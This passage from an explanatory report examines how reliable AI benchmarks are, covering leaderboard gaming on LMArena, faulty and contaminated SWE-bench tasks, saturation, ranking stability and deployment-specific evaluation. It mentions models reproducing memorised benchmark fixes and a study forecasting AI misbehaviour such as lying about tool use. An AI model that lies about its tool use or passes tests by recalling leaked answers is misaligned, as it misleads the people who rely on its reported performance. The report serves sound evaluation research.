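In a small experiment on LMArena's public leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each uncertain by about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the ratings agreed within normal noise. But a developer who publishes only the higher rating benefits from that noise. If a developer tested 27 identical copies with ratings this uncertain, the highest rating would average about 20 points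 above the model's true strength, assuming the ranges are the usual 95% ones. LMArena estimates a smaller advantage of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, and expects it to fade as new votes arrive.

Developers normally choose among versions that differ in substance, and those differences can affect the rating more than luck does. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059 in the same experiment, with nine models between them. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best version, and this is true for people who want what Arena voters like. But The Decoder reports that Meta later acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, and that the ordinary version did much worse. Anyone who chose Llama 4 by its rating would have received a different version from the one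 voters judged.

LMArena's September policy (2025) lets every developer test several versions of a model before release. The released model's rating is marked as preliminary until it receives enough new votes. Those votes should remove most of the luck from the rating, but developers can still withdraw a version, and new votes don't protect against a model tuned to the voters' taste.

The other number people quote from "The Leaderboard Illusion", a gain of 112%, comes from a different experiment. Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena material. They compared its answers with those of a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions, using GPT-4o as the judge. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. The last figure is 26.4 percentage points above the first, a relative gain of 112%.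 LMArena pointed out that this is not a rise in an Arena rating. The model's MMLU score slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%, so training on Arena data seems to have helped mainly with Arena-style questions.

Some developers get much more Arena data than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. Old questions help developers prepare because some come up again. In the researchers' sample, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

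### OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses real bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the model's change fixes the bug without breaking anything else. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. It published these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the set became a standard way to report progress in coding.

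By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

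The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gave the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably.

In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests checked whether three had been fixed.

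OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over up to 15 turns per task, to find out what they remembered. Given a short piece of one task description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a description and its fix from little more than the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second model checked that it had not given too much away. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model remembered, so the results prove that the models had been exposed to the tasks but don't show how much this raised their scores.

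The Decoder noted that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to retire a test on which rivals looked good. But the examples also count against OpenAI's own model, and anyone can compare them with the original code.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) had described it as a contamination-resistant set of 1,865 harder tasks, all human-verified, from 41 projects, some of them private. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks came from projects whose licences require people who reuse the code to share their own, a choice meant to discourage AI developers from training on it. A licence is a weak barrier because the code is still on the web, but OpenAI found less contamination than in the earlier benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

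The tests were a bigger problem. One day after OpenAI's recommendation, *swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that tests checked too little. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but the tests supplied an address every time. Another task had a test that only a wrong answer could pass, because the task's makers had copied the test from a project before someone corrected it.

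OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

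Some faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specified one space when the hidden test required two. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June, after finding that some models had copied fixes from a project's history. With a replacement test, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points in the firm's ranking of coding agents, overtaking Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

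### Errors in opposite directions

A test that rejects correct work lowers scores, while a leaked answer or a test that checks too little raises them. These errors do not reliably cancel out, because they affect models differently. A leaked answer especially helps on a task whose description leaves out a necessary detail, since the answer can supply it.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 of them are unfair because they require a detail that the task doesn't state. Model A can properly solve 90% of all the tasks. It passes 72 of the 80 fair ones but fails all 20 unfair ones because it doesn't have the missing details, so it scores 72%. Model B can properly solve only 75%. It passes 60 of the fair tasks, plus 15 of the unfair ones because it has memorized the missing details, so it scores 75% and ranks first. Model B's score also matches its true ability, so the score doesn't look suspicious.

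SWE-bench Verified shows both errors. If no honest solution could pass the 82 faulty tasks, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and those tasks would partly explain why progress slowed near 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that was described in later release notes but not in the task. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

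In OpenAI's figures for SWE-bench Pro, a score of 80.3% means about 587 passes out of 731. By the agents' count, 531 tasks were sound and another 30 had tests that checked too little. Even a model that passed all 561 would need 26 more passes from tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. The model may have remembered, copied or guessed what those tests required, or some of the tasks may have been less faulty than the agents judged. To correct the score, evaluators therefore have to fix or remove the faulty tasks and run the models again, since they can't just add or subtract 30%.

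### When the top scores bunch together

A benchmark with perfect tasks and no leaks can still become saturated. Akhtar and colleagues apply the term when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. Their index measures the first of these conditions. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n tasks:

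- uncertainty of the gap: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
- relative gap: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- saturation index: exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with its uncertainty. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%, a gap of 0.01. The uncertainty is 0.0338, so R = 0.01 / 0.0338, or about 0.30, and the index is 0.92.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index |
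|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Mixed questions, regularly renewed | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | Maths problems | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems, added over time | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult expert questions | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The formula divides by √n, where a standard calculation would divide by n, because the benchmarks ranged from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand and the researchers did not want the largest to dominate. This treats the 500 problems in MATH-500 as about 22. With n instead of √n, the index for MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to 0.14. The benchmarks stay in broadly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% keep the same label on the researchers' five-step scale from very low to very high. The index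 is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one is finished.

Akhtar and colleagues applied it to 60 text-based benchmarks, chosen mainly from those that major developers used repeatedly in their reports between 2022 and 2025. They found high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) in 29 of them, including 14 with an index of 0.9 or more.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Of those released in the past two years, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but in a model that accounted for several properties together, age and the number of tasks had the most consistent effects. The researchers suggest that developers keep optimising for a familiar test until their results converge. However, better models would produce the same pattern,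 and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses uncertainty, and a larger n lowers both the uncertainty and the index. If MATH-500 had 2,000 problems and the same scores, its index would fall to 0.84. Larger tests are still useful in practice because they can detect smaller differences.

Several popular protections made no clear difference. Benchmarks that required free-form answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks held up better than others of comparable age, and the researchers mention ARC-AGI as one that had lasted. That advantage may be temporary, given recent scores on ARC-AGI-3.

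Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent it. But they had only 4 private benchmarks to compare with 56 public ones, so they could easily have missed a considerable benefit. Secrecy is also meant to keep answers out of the training data, and a private test that does this perfectly will still saturate once models become good at its tasks.

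### When saturation means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news, because if the best models all score near the ceiling of a valid test, they may have mastered the task. The index alone cannot show this because it doesn't account for how high the scores are. LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its top models score only about 79%. The researchers call this stagnation, meaning that the models are equally good, or equally limited, and a new method might separate them again.

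High scores are not enough to show mastery either. Akhtar and colleagues list MATH-500 as contaminated, so a score of 99% on it could include some recall. Fresh tasks can help distinguish mastery from recall, just as they reveal overfitting. Reading the remaining failures also helps. If most of them come from faults in the test, as in the SWE-bench audits, the models may be closer to the real ceiling than their scores suggest. If they are genuine mistakes of one type, the models have a weakness that the average score doesn't show.

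A high score also shows mastery only of the kinds of tasks tested. Suppose five models all get 98% of the bank's simple fee requests right, the result holds on new requests, and the few errors are harmless. The bank can then reasonably treat simple fees as solved and stop using them to choose between the models. But it has still learned nothing about how the models handle disputed payments, where the agent in the earlier example got only 40% right.

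## What are standard public benchmarks still good for?

Public benchmarks let buyers compare products on the same test. If the bank stops trusting them and asks five vendors for their own test results, each vendor will choose tasks, a harness and a scoring rule that suit its product, and the bank won't be able to compare the five figures. Computer buyers had the same problem in the 1960s. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarks back to "computer selection", in which a buyer ran one program on several machines to decide which to purchase. By 1976 the US government was using standard libraries of mock programs when it bought computer systems.

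AI researchers adopted a similar arrangement in the 1980s, with public training data, a group of competitors and a referee who scored them all. A shared test like this can show that a favoured method has no advantage over its rivals. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA, on which the most advanced speech recognition did no better than "dumb" statistical methods.

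Public results are also easy for outsiders to check. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 language models on a laptop without running any of them, because another team had published whether each model got each question right. Outsiders can find faulty tasks too, as the LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro showed. Only the bank can look for faults in its private test, which may have just as many.

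A private test also requires trust in whoever runs it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems that Epoch AI created with OpenAI's funding. The two companies kept the partnership secret until OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, with a record FrontierMath score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Outsiders had no way to check the score, though none of this proves it was wrong.

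### Hardt's argument about rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes a scientific case for benchmarks in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the usual complaints about gaming, overfitting, bias and poor transfer to the real world. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test sets locked away, but they put them on the internet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and asks why they worked anyway.

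The answer is that rankings often carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. A simple way to see how this can happen is to split the score of model i into three parts:

scoreᵢ = qᵢ + s + uᵢ

Here q is the model's quality, s is an error that all models share, and u is an error specific to one model. When the bank subtracts one model's score from another's, s drops out. If leaked answers add 10 points to every model's score, the scores are inflated but the ranking is still right. The ranking goes wrong when the difference in u between two models outweighs the difference in q, for instance because only one has seen the answers.

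The bank's rule that an agent goes live once it scores 90% depends on the absolute score, so an error that shifts every system's score can lead the bank to approve or reject an agent wrongly. Such an error is less likely to affect a choice between two vendors, but an error in only one vendor's score can still change which one looks better.

### Rebuilt image tests and Kaggle contests

The classic evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They drew 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. They then tested a decade's worth of models on the new sets.

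Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models barely changed, and two straight lines described the results well (accuracies in per cent):

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

On the ImageNet line, models that originally scored 80% and 75% would get 68.6% and 63.05%, so the gap between them grows slightly. This is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the drop. Later models had been tuned more on the old images, so overfitting should have hurt them most, yet their scores fell the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, the models' scores almost exactly matched their original ImageNet scores.

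The ranking was less reliable among models with similar scores. The top model on the old ImageNet images fell to third place on the new ones, and the fourth rose to first. These two models had scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones.

A rebuilt test can differ in difficulty from the original, so it cannot cleanly isolate overfitting. Kaggle contests isolate it better because they usually split the test examples at random into two parts, show contestants their scores on one part during the contest, and use the other part to pick the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 contests, focusing on the 34 that used plain accuracy. The two scores matched closely across submissions as a whole in all but one of those 34, where the organisers had not made a truly random split.

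Two more contests stood out for overfitting among their top tenth of submissions. One had only 90 examples in the visible part, and the other used brain recordings from only seven people. Elsewhere the overfitting was typically less than one percentage point. Some of it was probably real, since large gaps were more common than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions.

The two studies suggest that years of competition did less damage to these tests than one might expect from Goodhart's law, while a small change in how people collected the tasks moved scores by more than 10 points. The bank should therefore expect a published score to differ from the score on its own requests, even if nobody has gamed the benchmark. However, Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because contestants with similar scores can swap places by chance. Kaggle's contestants also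 didn't have the test answers, whereas the answers to many language-model benchmarks are on the web.

### Do rankings of language models replicate?

Language models pose a new problem for Hardt's argument. Image researchers could retrain every model on the same data. When they did this with ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Language model developers each use their own training data, so some models are better prepared for a benchmark than others, an effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured.

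Model rankings change little on close copies of a test. Xiao and Cheng compared results on four benchmarks with those on paraphrased questions and newly written equivalents. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.997 for the paraphrases and 0.972 for the new questions. On HellaSwag alone, the correlation with the new questions was 0.862. If these are the usual Spearman coefficients, the typical shift among the 47 models on new questions was about three places overall and seven on HellaSwag.

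To check whether their method could detect contamination, Xiao and Cheng also applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On GSM8K, one such model fell 17 places when they switched to paraphrased questions, and another fell 10. Among the public models, only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed clear signs of an unequal advantage on both comparisons.

The models were mostly from 2024 or earlier, and a determined developer could evade the check. Comparing original and paraphrased questions did not detect models trained on the paraphrased test; only the newly written questions did. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that rewording MMLU largely preserved the ranking of 23 models, while rewording SQuAD, a reading test, and AMEGA, a test of adherence to medical guidelines, changed it noticeably more.

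Buyers usually need more than this, because their own tasks are not reworded benchmark questions. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average, compared with 50% by chance. Even the two maths benchmarks reached only 0.55.

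When the researchers gave every model the same practice first, average agreement rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs, and it improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement with a method that needs no separate training examples. Before the adjustment, model rankings on GSM8K were consistent with those on a variant of it but not with those on MathQA, another set of maths problems.

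This supports a narrower version of Hardt's argument. When models have had equal preparation, their ranking on one benchmark is a good guide to their ranking on others. That helps a company that plans to train an open model for its own work, although the largest model in the study had only 14 billion parameters. The bank is buying a finished agent, so the lower figure of 0.52 is more relevant to it.

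Small differences at the top of a ranking deserve particular suspicion. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight models by how reproducible their results were, then redrew the sample of prompts 10,000 times. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of usable draws, but the top two each kept their place in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The study is small and ranks models on an unusual property, but near-ties will make any ranking unstable in the same way.

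Leaderboards that combine many tasks by average rank can also reverse the order of two models when other models are added, a weakness Hardt compares to the paradoxes of voting. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on the third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Suppose two weak models are then added that finish behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B still averages 1.67 and takes the lead, though neither model has changed. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this reversal, but then a task with widely spread scores can dominate the total.

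### The Ladder

Organisers can also design a leaderboard so that contestants learn less from it. Every score on an ordinary leaderboard reveals information about the hidden answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant could submit many sets of random answers, flip every set that scores below 50%, and combine all the sets by majority vote. In a simulation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015), this raised the score from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions, though the contestant would still score about 50% on new questions.

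Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a rule that blocks this attack. The organiser first chooses a margin, say one percentage point, and then does the following for each contestant:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden answers.
2. Compare it with the contestant's best displayed score.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, display it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
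4. Otherwise, display the old best score again.

If the display shows 80% and the next submission scores 80.7%, the contestant still sees 80%. A submission that scores 81.4% changes the display to 81%, and the next one has to exceed 82% to change it again. The contestant can't tell whether a failed attempt was slightly better or much worse, so they learn little from small random gains. With a one-point margin, the display can rise about 100 times at most, however many submissions the contestant makes.

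This limits how far the displayed score can drift from the true quality of the contestant's best submission. With k submissions and n test examples, the error of the Ladder is at most of the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3),

while the attack on an ordinary leaderboard produces an error of the order of √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the second expression by 10 and the first by only about 1.26.

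Blum and Hardt also devised a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, from the variation between a new submission and the previous best. When they tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. Zheng later found that a contestant could defeat the automatic version by swapping two answers at a time.

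The guarantee needs a lot of data. Zheng estimates that a precision of 10 points takes about 1,000 examples, and a precision of 1 point takes about a million. By the same estimate, the bank's 500 requests would give a precision of roughly 13 points. These are worst-case figures, and ordinary vendors will do less damage than a deliberate attacker, but the bank couldn't rely on the theory to distinguish a score of 90% from one of 85%.

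The Ladder limits the overfitting that comes from repeated feedback. It can't help if the model saw the answers in training, practised the type of task or exploits the scoring code, because the first submission's score will already be inflated. It also fails when one contestant has many accounts, and with a new account for every submission it works exactly like an ordinary leaderboard. Meta's 27 anonymous versions on Chatbot Arena, each with its own rating, would have had much the same effect.

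### Claims of generality

Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they mainly object to the claims people make about them. They compare a benchmark for "language understanding" to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. Any test uses particular tasks, sources and metrics, so a high score can't establish a general ability.

One reply to the objection is to claim less for the test. A buyer in 1962 wanted to know which machine ran a given program fastest, and a test could show that without defining computing ability. Hardt's evidence supports a bolder reply, because ImageNet was also finite and specific, yet models that did better on it usually did better on other image datasets. The objection has more force for language models. Agreement between their benchmarks is only 0.52, so a bank shouldn't infer from a high maths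 score that a model will handle refunds well.

In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the ImageNet study, credits shared datasets and open competition with much of the field's success but thinks that customers' spending, not leaderboards, will decide the value of generative AI. He may be right about the market as a whole, but an individual buyer still has to choose which products to try before spending anything.

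### Who sets the standard

Branford and Kraft object to the power that benchmarks give a few wealthy, mostly Western institutions. These institutions create the most influential benchmarks, and other researchers must compete on their terms or risk being ignored. Several popular question sets contain too many questions about men and Western places, so developers have little reason to collect data about other people and places. Users have to accept scores they can't meaningfully contest. Drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, Branford and Kraft describe these effects as forms of oppression that can arise without anyone intending harm.

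They argue that a new benchmark matters only if others adopt it, and that large companies are best placed to turn a good score into sales and influence. So they think the reply that benchmarks are open and anyone can publish one misses the point. They want evaluation to be local, specific to its use and repeated over time, with the affected people helping to decide what counts as good.

The case for local evaluation is strong, and a bank with customers in Nairobi has good reason not to rely on questions about Western life. But Branford and Kraft also say that many prominent benchmarks do nothing but mislead the public and shut people out, which is too harsh given how well some rankings replicate. Their evidence of bias also depends on public datasets, because researchers found the skewed questions by reading them. A small buyer that gave up public tests might have less power, because it would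 have only the vendor's word. It can use a public benchmark for a first comparison and still let its own customers help define success.

### Drawing up a shortlist

Suppose the bank is considering 20 models, and the public ranking agrees with the ranking on the bank's own work as well as two of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks agree with each other (τ = 0.52). If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a rough calculation puts the best model for the bank first in the public ranking only a little over a third of the time, and in the top five about four times in five.

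The bank should therefore use the public ranking to choose five or so models to test, and base the final choice on its own test. It should use benchmarks close to its work, with results from the same harness, and treat models within the margin of error as tied. If sixth place is half a point behind fifth, both belong on the list. The bank can usually drop a model far behind the rest, unless the model has a strength that the benchmark doesn't cover, such as fluency in the language most of the bank's customers speak.

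The bank can also use public scores to check a vendor's claims. If a vendor says its model beats a rival on a public test, someone else can rerun the test on both models. Researchers and regulators can use the same scores to follow broad progress, provided they allow for changes in how models are prepared for the tests and replace saturated tests. But the bank can't learn from a public score how many refunds an agent will get wrong, so it shouldn't use one to decide when the agent goes live, how large a refund the agent may approve or how much the vendor earns.

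## What does a measure built for one deployment add, and how is it built?

To find out how many refunds an agent will get wrong, the bank has to test it on refunds, under the conditions in which customers will use it. That takes more work than reading a leaderboard, so the bank needs some idea of how misleading a public score could be. The best evidence comes from medicine and programming, where researchers have compared models' test results with the results people got when using the models.

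### Medical advice

Andrew Bean and other researchers at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, three groups each had access to one language model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use any source, such as an internet search. The researchers also tested the models without participants.

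| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | about 43% |
| People using other sources | 47% | about 43% |

The chat logs help explain the drop. The models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of cases, well below 94.9%, partly because participants left out details that the models needed. Participants then often failed to pick the right suggestion from a mix of good and bad ones. The models' advice also depended on how participants worded their symptoms. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes two participants who reported the symptoms of a bleed on the brain. The model told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, and the one who wrote of a "terrible" headache to lie down in a darkened room.

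Exam scores did little to predict this. On MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, the models did better than the people using them in 26 of 30 comparisons. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam while user results were below 20%.

The 94.9% figure may overstate how well the models perform. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg, quoted by heise online, suspects that people experienced with language models wrote the questions for that part of the study. Participants were also acting out a scenario instead of worrying about their own health, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details.

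For a buyer, the control group is the most useful part of the design to copy. It revealed that people were better at naming the condition without a chatbot. The bank likewise needs to know how customers fare with its existing help pages and phone line. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls for tests with real users before deployment, like clinical trials for new medicines. The bank's 500 replayed requests are not a substitute for such tests, because a simulated customer may volunteer facts that a real one would leave out.

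### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified grades fixes with hidden tests, but in a real project a maintainer reads each fix and decides whether to accept it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to find out how often their decisions match the test results. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports their reviews of 296 fixes by five models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

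The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap would have been 34.9 points, because the maintainers' inconsistency would have counted against the models. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of these only had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug.

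METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a fix after criticism, and better instructions might have solved many of the style problems. Newer models may also do better.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier and much smaller experiment, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 programming tasks. Researchers read 15 of its solutions and found none ready to use. They roughly estimated that the four that had passed the tests needed about 26 minutes of further work each, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. A company deciding whether to use such an agent would learn more from that estimate than from the test pass rate or the share of solutions ready to use.

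Maintainers' approval is also a proxy. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Only 18 clearly did so on the main workload, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. If the bank scores its agent by what an experienced reviewer would have paid, the bank will also miss whatever that reviewer tends to miss.

### Where public data predicted well

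Some public data do predict behaviour in use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. An AI grader checked the new replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those in OpenAI's live traffic.

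For three recent models, the forecasts were within a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Even rough forecasts were informative, because the behaviours ranged from very rare to fairly common. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tool use, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

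Unlike most benchmarks, WildChat contains conversations that nobody chose for their difficulty. Although all of it was public, it worked only where it resembled current use. The bank's agent pays refunds through software, so public chats are a poor guide for it.

Rankings are safer to rely on than scores for agents, as they are for other models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found across eight agent benchmarks that a subset of the tasks preserves the agents' ranking better than it preserves their scores.

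### Common faults in benchmarks

How researchers build their tests partly explains the gap between scores and use. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of six leading conferences and had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for construct validity. Andrew Bean led both this review and the medical trial.

Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. For 12.3%, all the tasks came from data that happened to be available, and another 27.0% relied partly on such data. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers' agreement on a sample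 of 46 papers was moderate and the review leaves out tests that companies publish themselves.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the quality they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, draw a representative sample of tasks, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, study the errors, and justify the claim that the test measures that quality. GSM8K does fairly well on this checklist. It has a clear subject and original questions, and it is generally valid for school maths. Its validity is doubtful when people cite it as evidence of logical reasoning in general, and its makers did not analyse the models' errors.

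A benchmark's name is an especially poor guide to what it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. In a subset of the tests, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or an AI judge, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or careless reading, and BBQ's accuracy rankings resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, because a word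 like "safety" covers several things. The bank should read the questions in a "customer service" benchmark before relying on its title.

### Start with the decision

The bank's own test can fail in the same ways if it begins with whatever data are at hand. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators begin with the claim they want to make and then write an "evaluation contract", which states what must be true for the data to support that claim. Their main example is self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California had to report their mileage and their "disengagements", the occasions when the automated system stopped driving. These reports are useful for monitoring a company but are a poor way to rank companies that test on different roads. A study of Waymo's cars supported a stronger comparison because it compared their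 crash rate over 7.14 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers.

For the bank, the decision is whether the agent may refund up to $200 without asking staff. The claim might be that, under the current refund policy and with the current tools, the agent will handle at least 90% of requests correctly over its first three months. The contract could then deal with the five kinds of mismatch that Lin and colleagues describe:

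| Possible mismatch | What the bank's contract could state |
|---|---|
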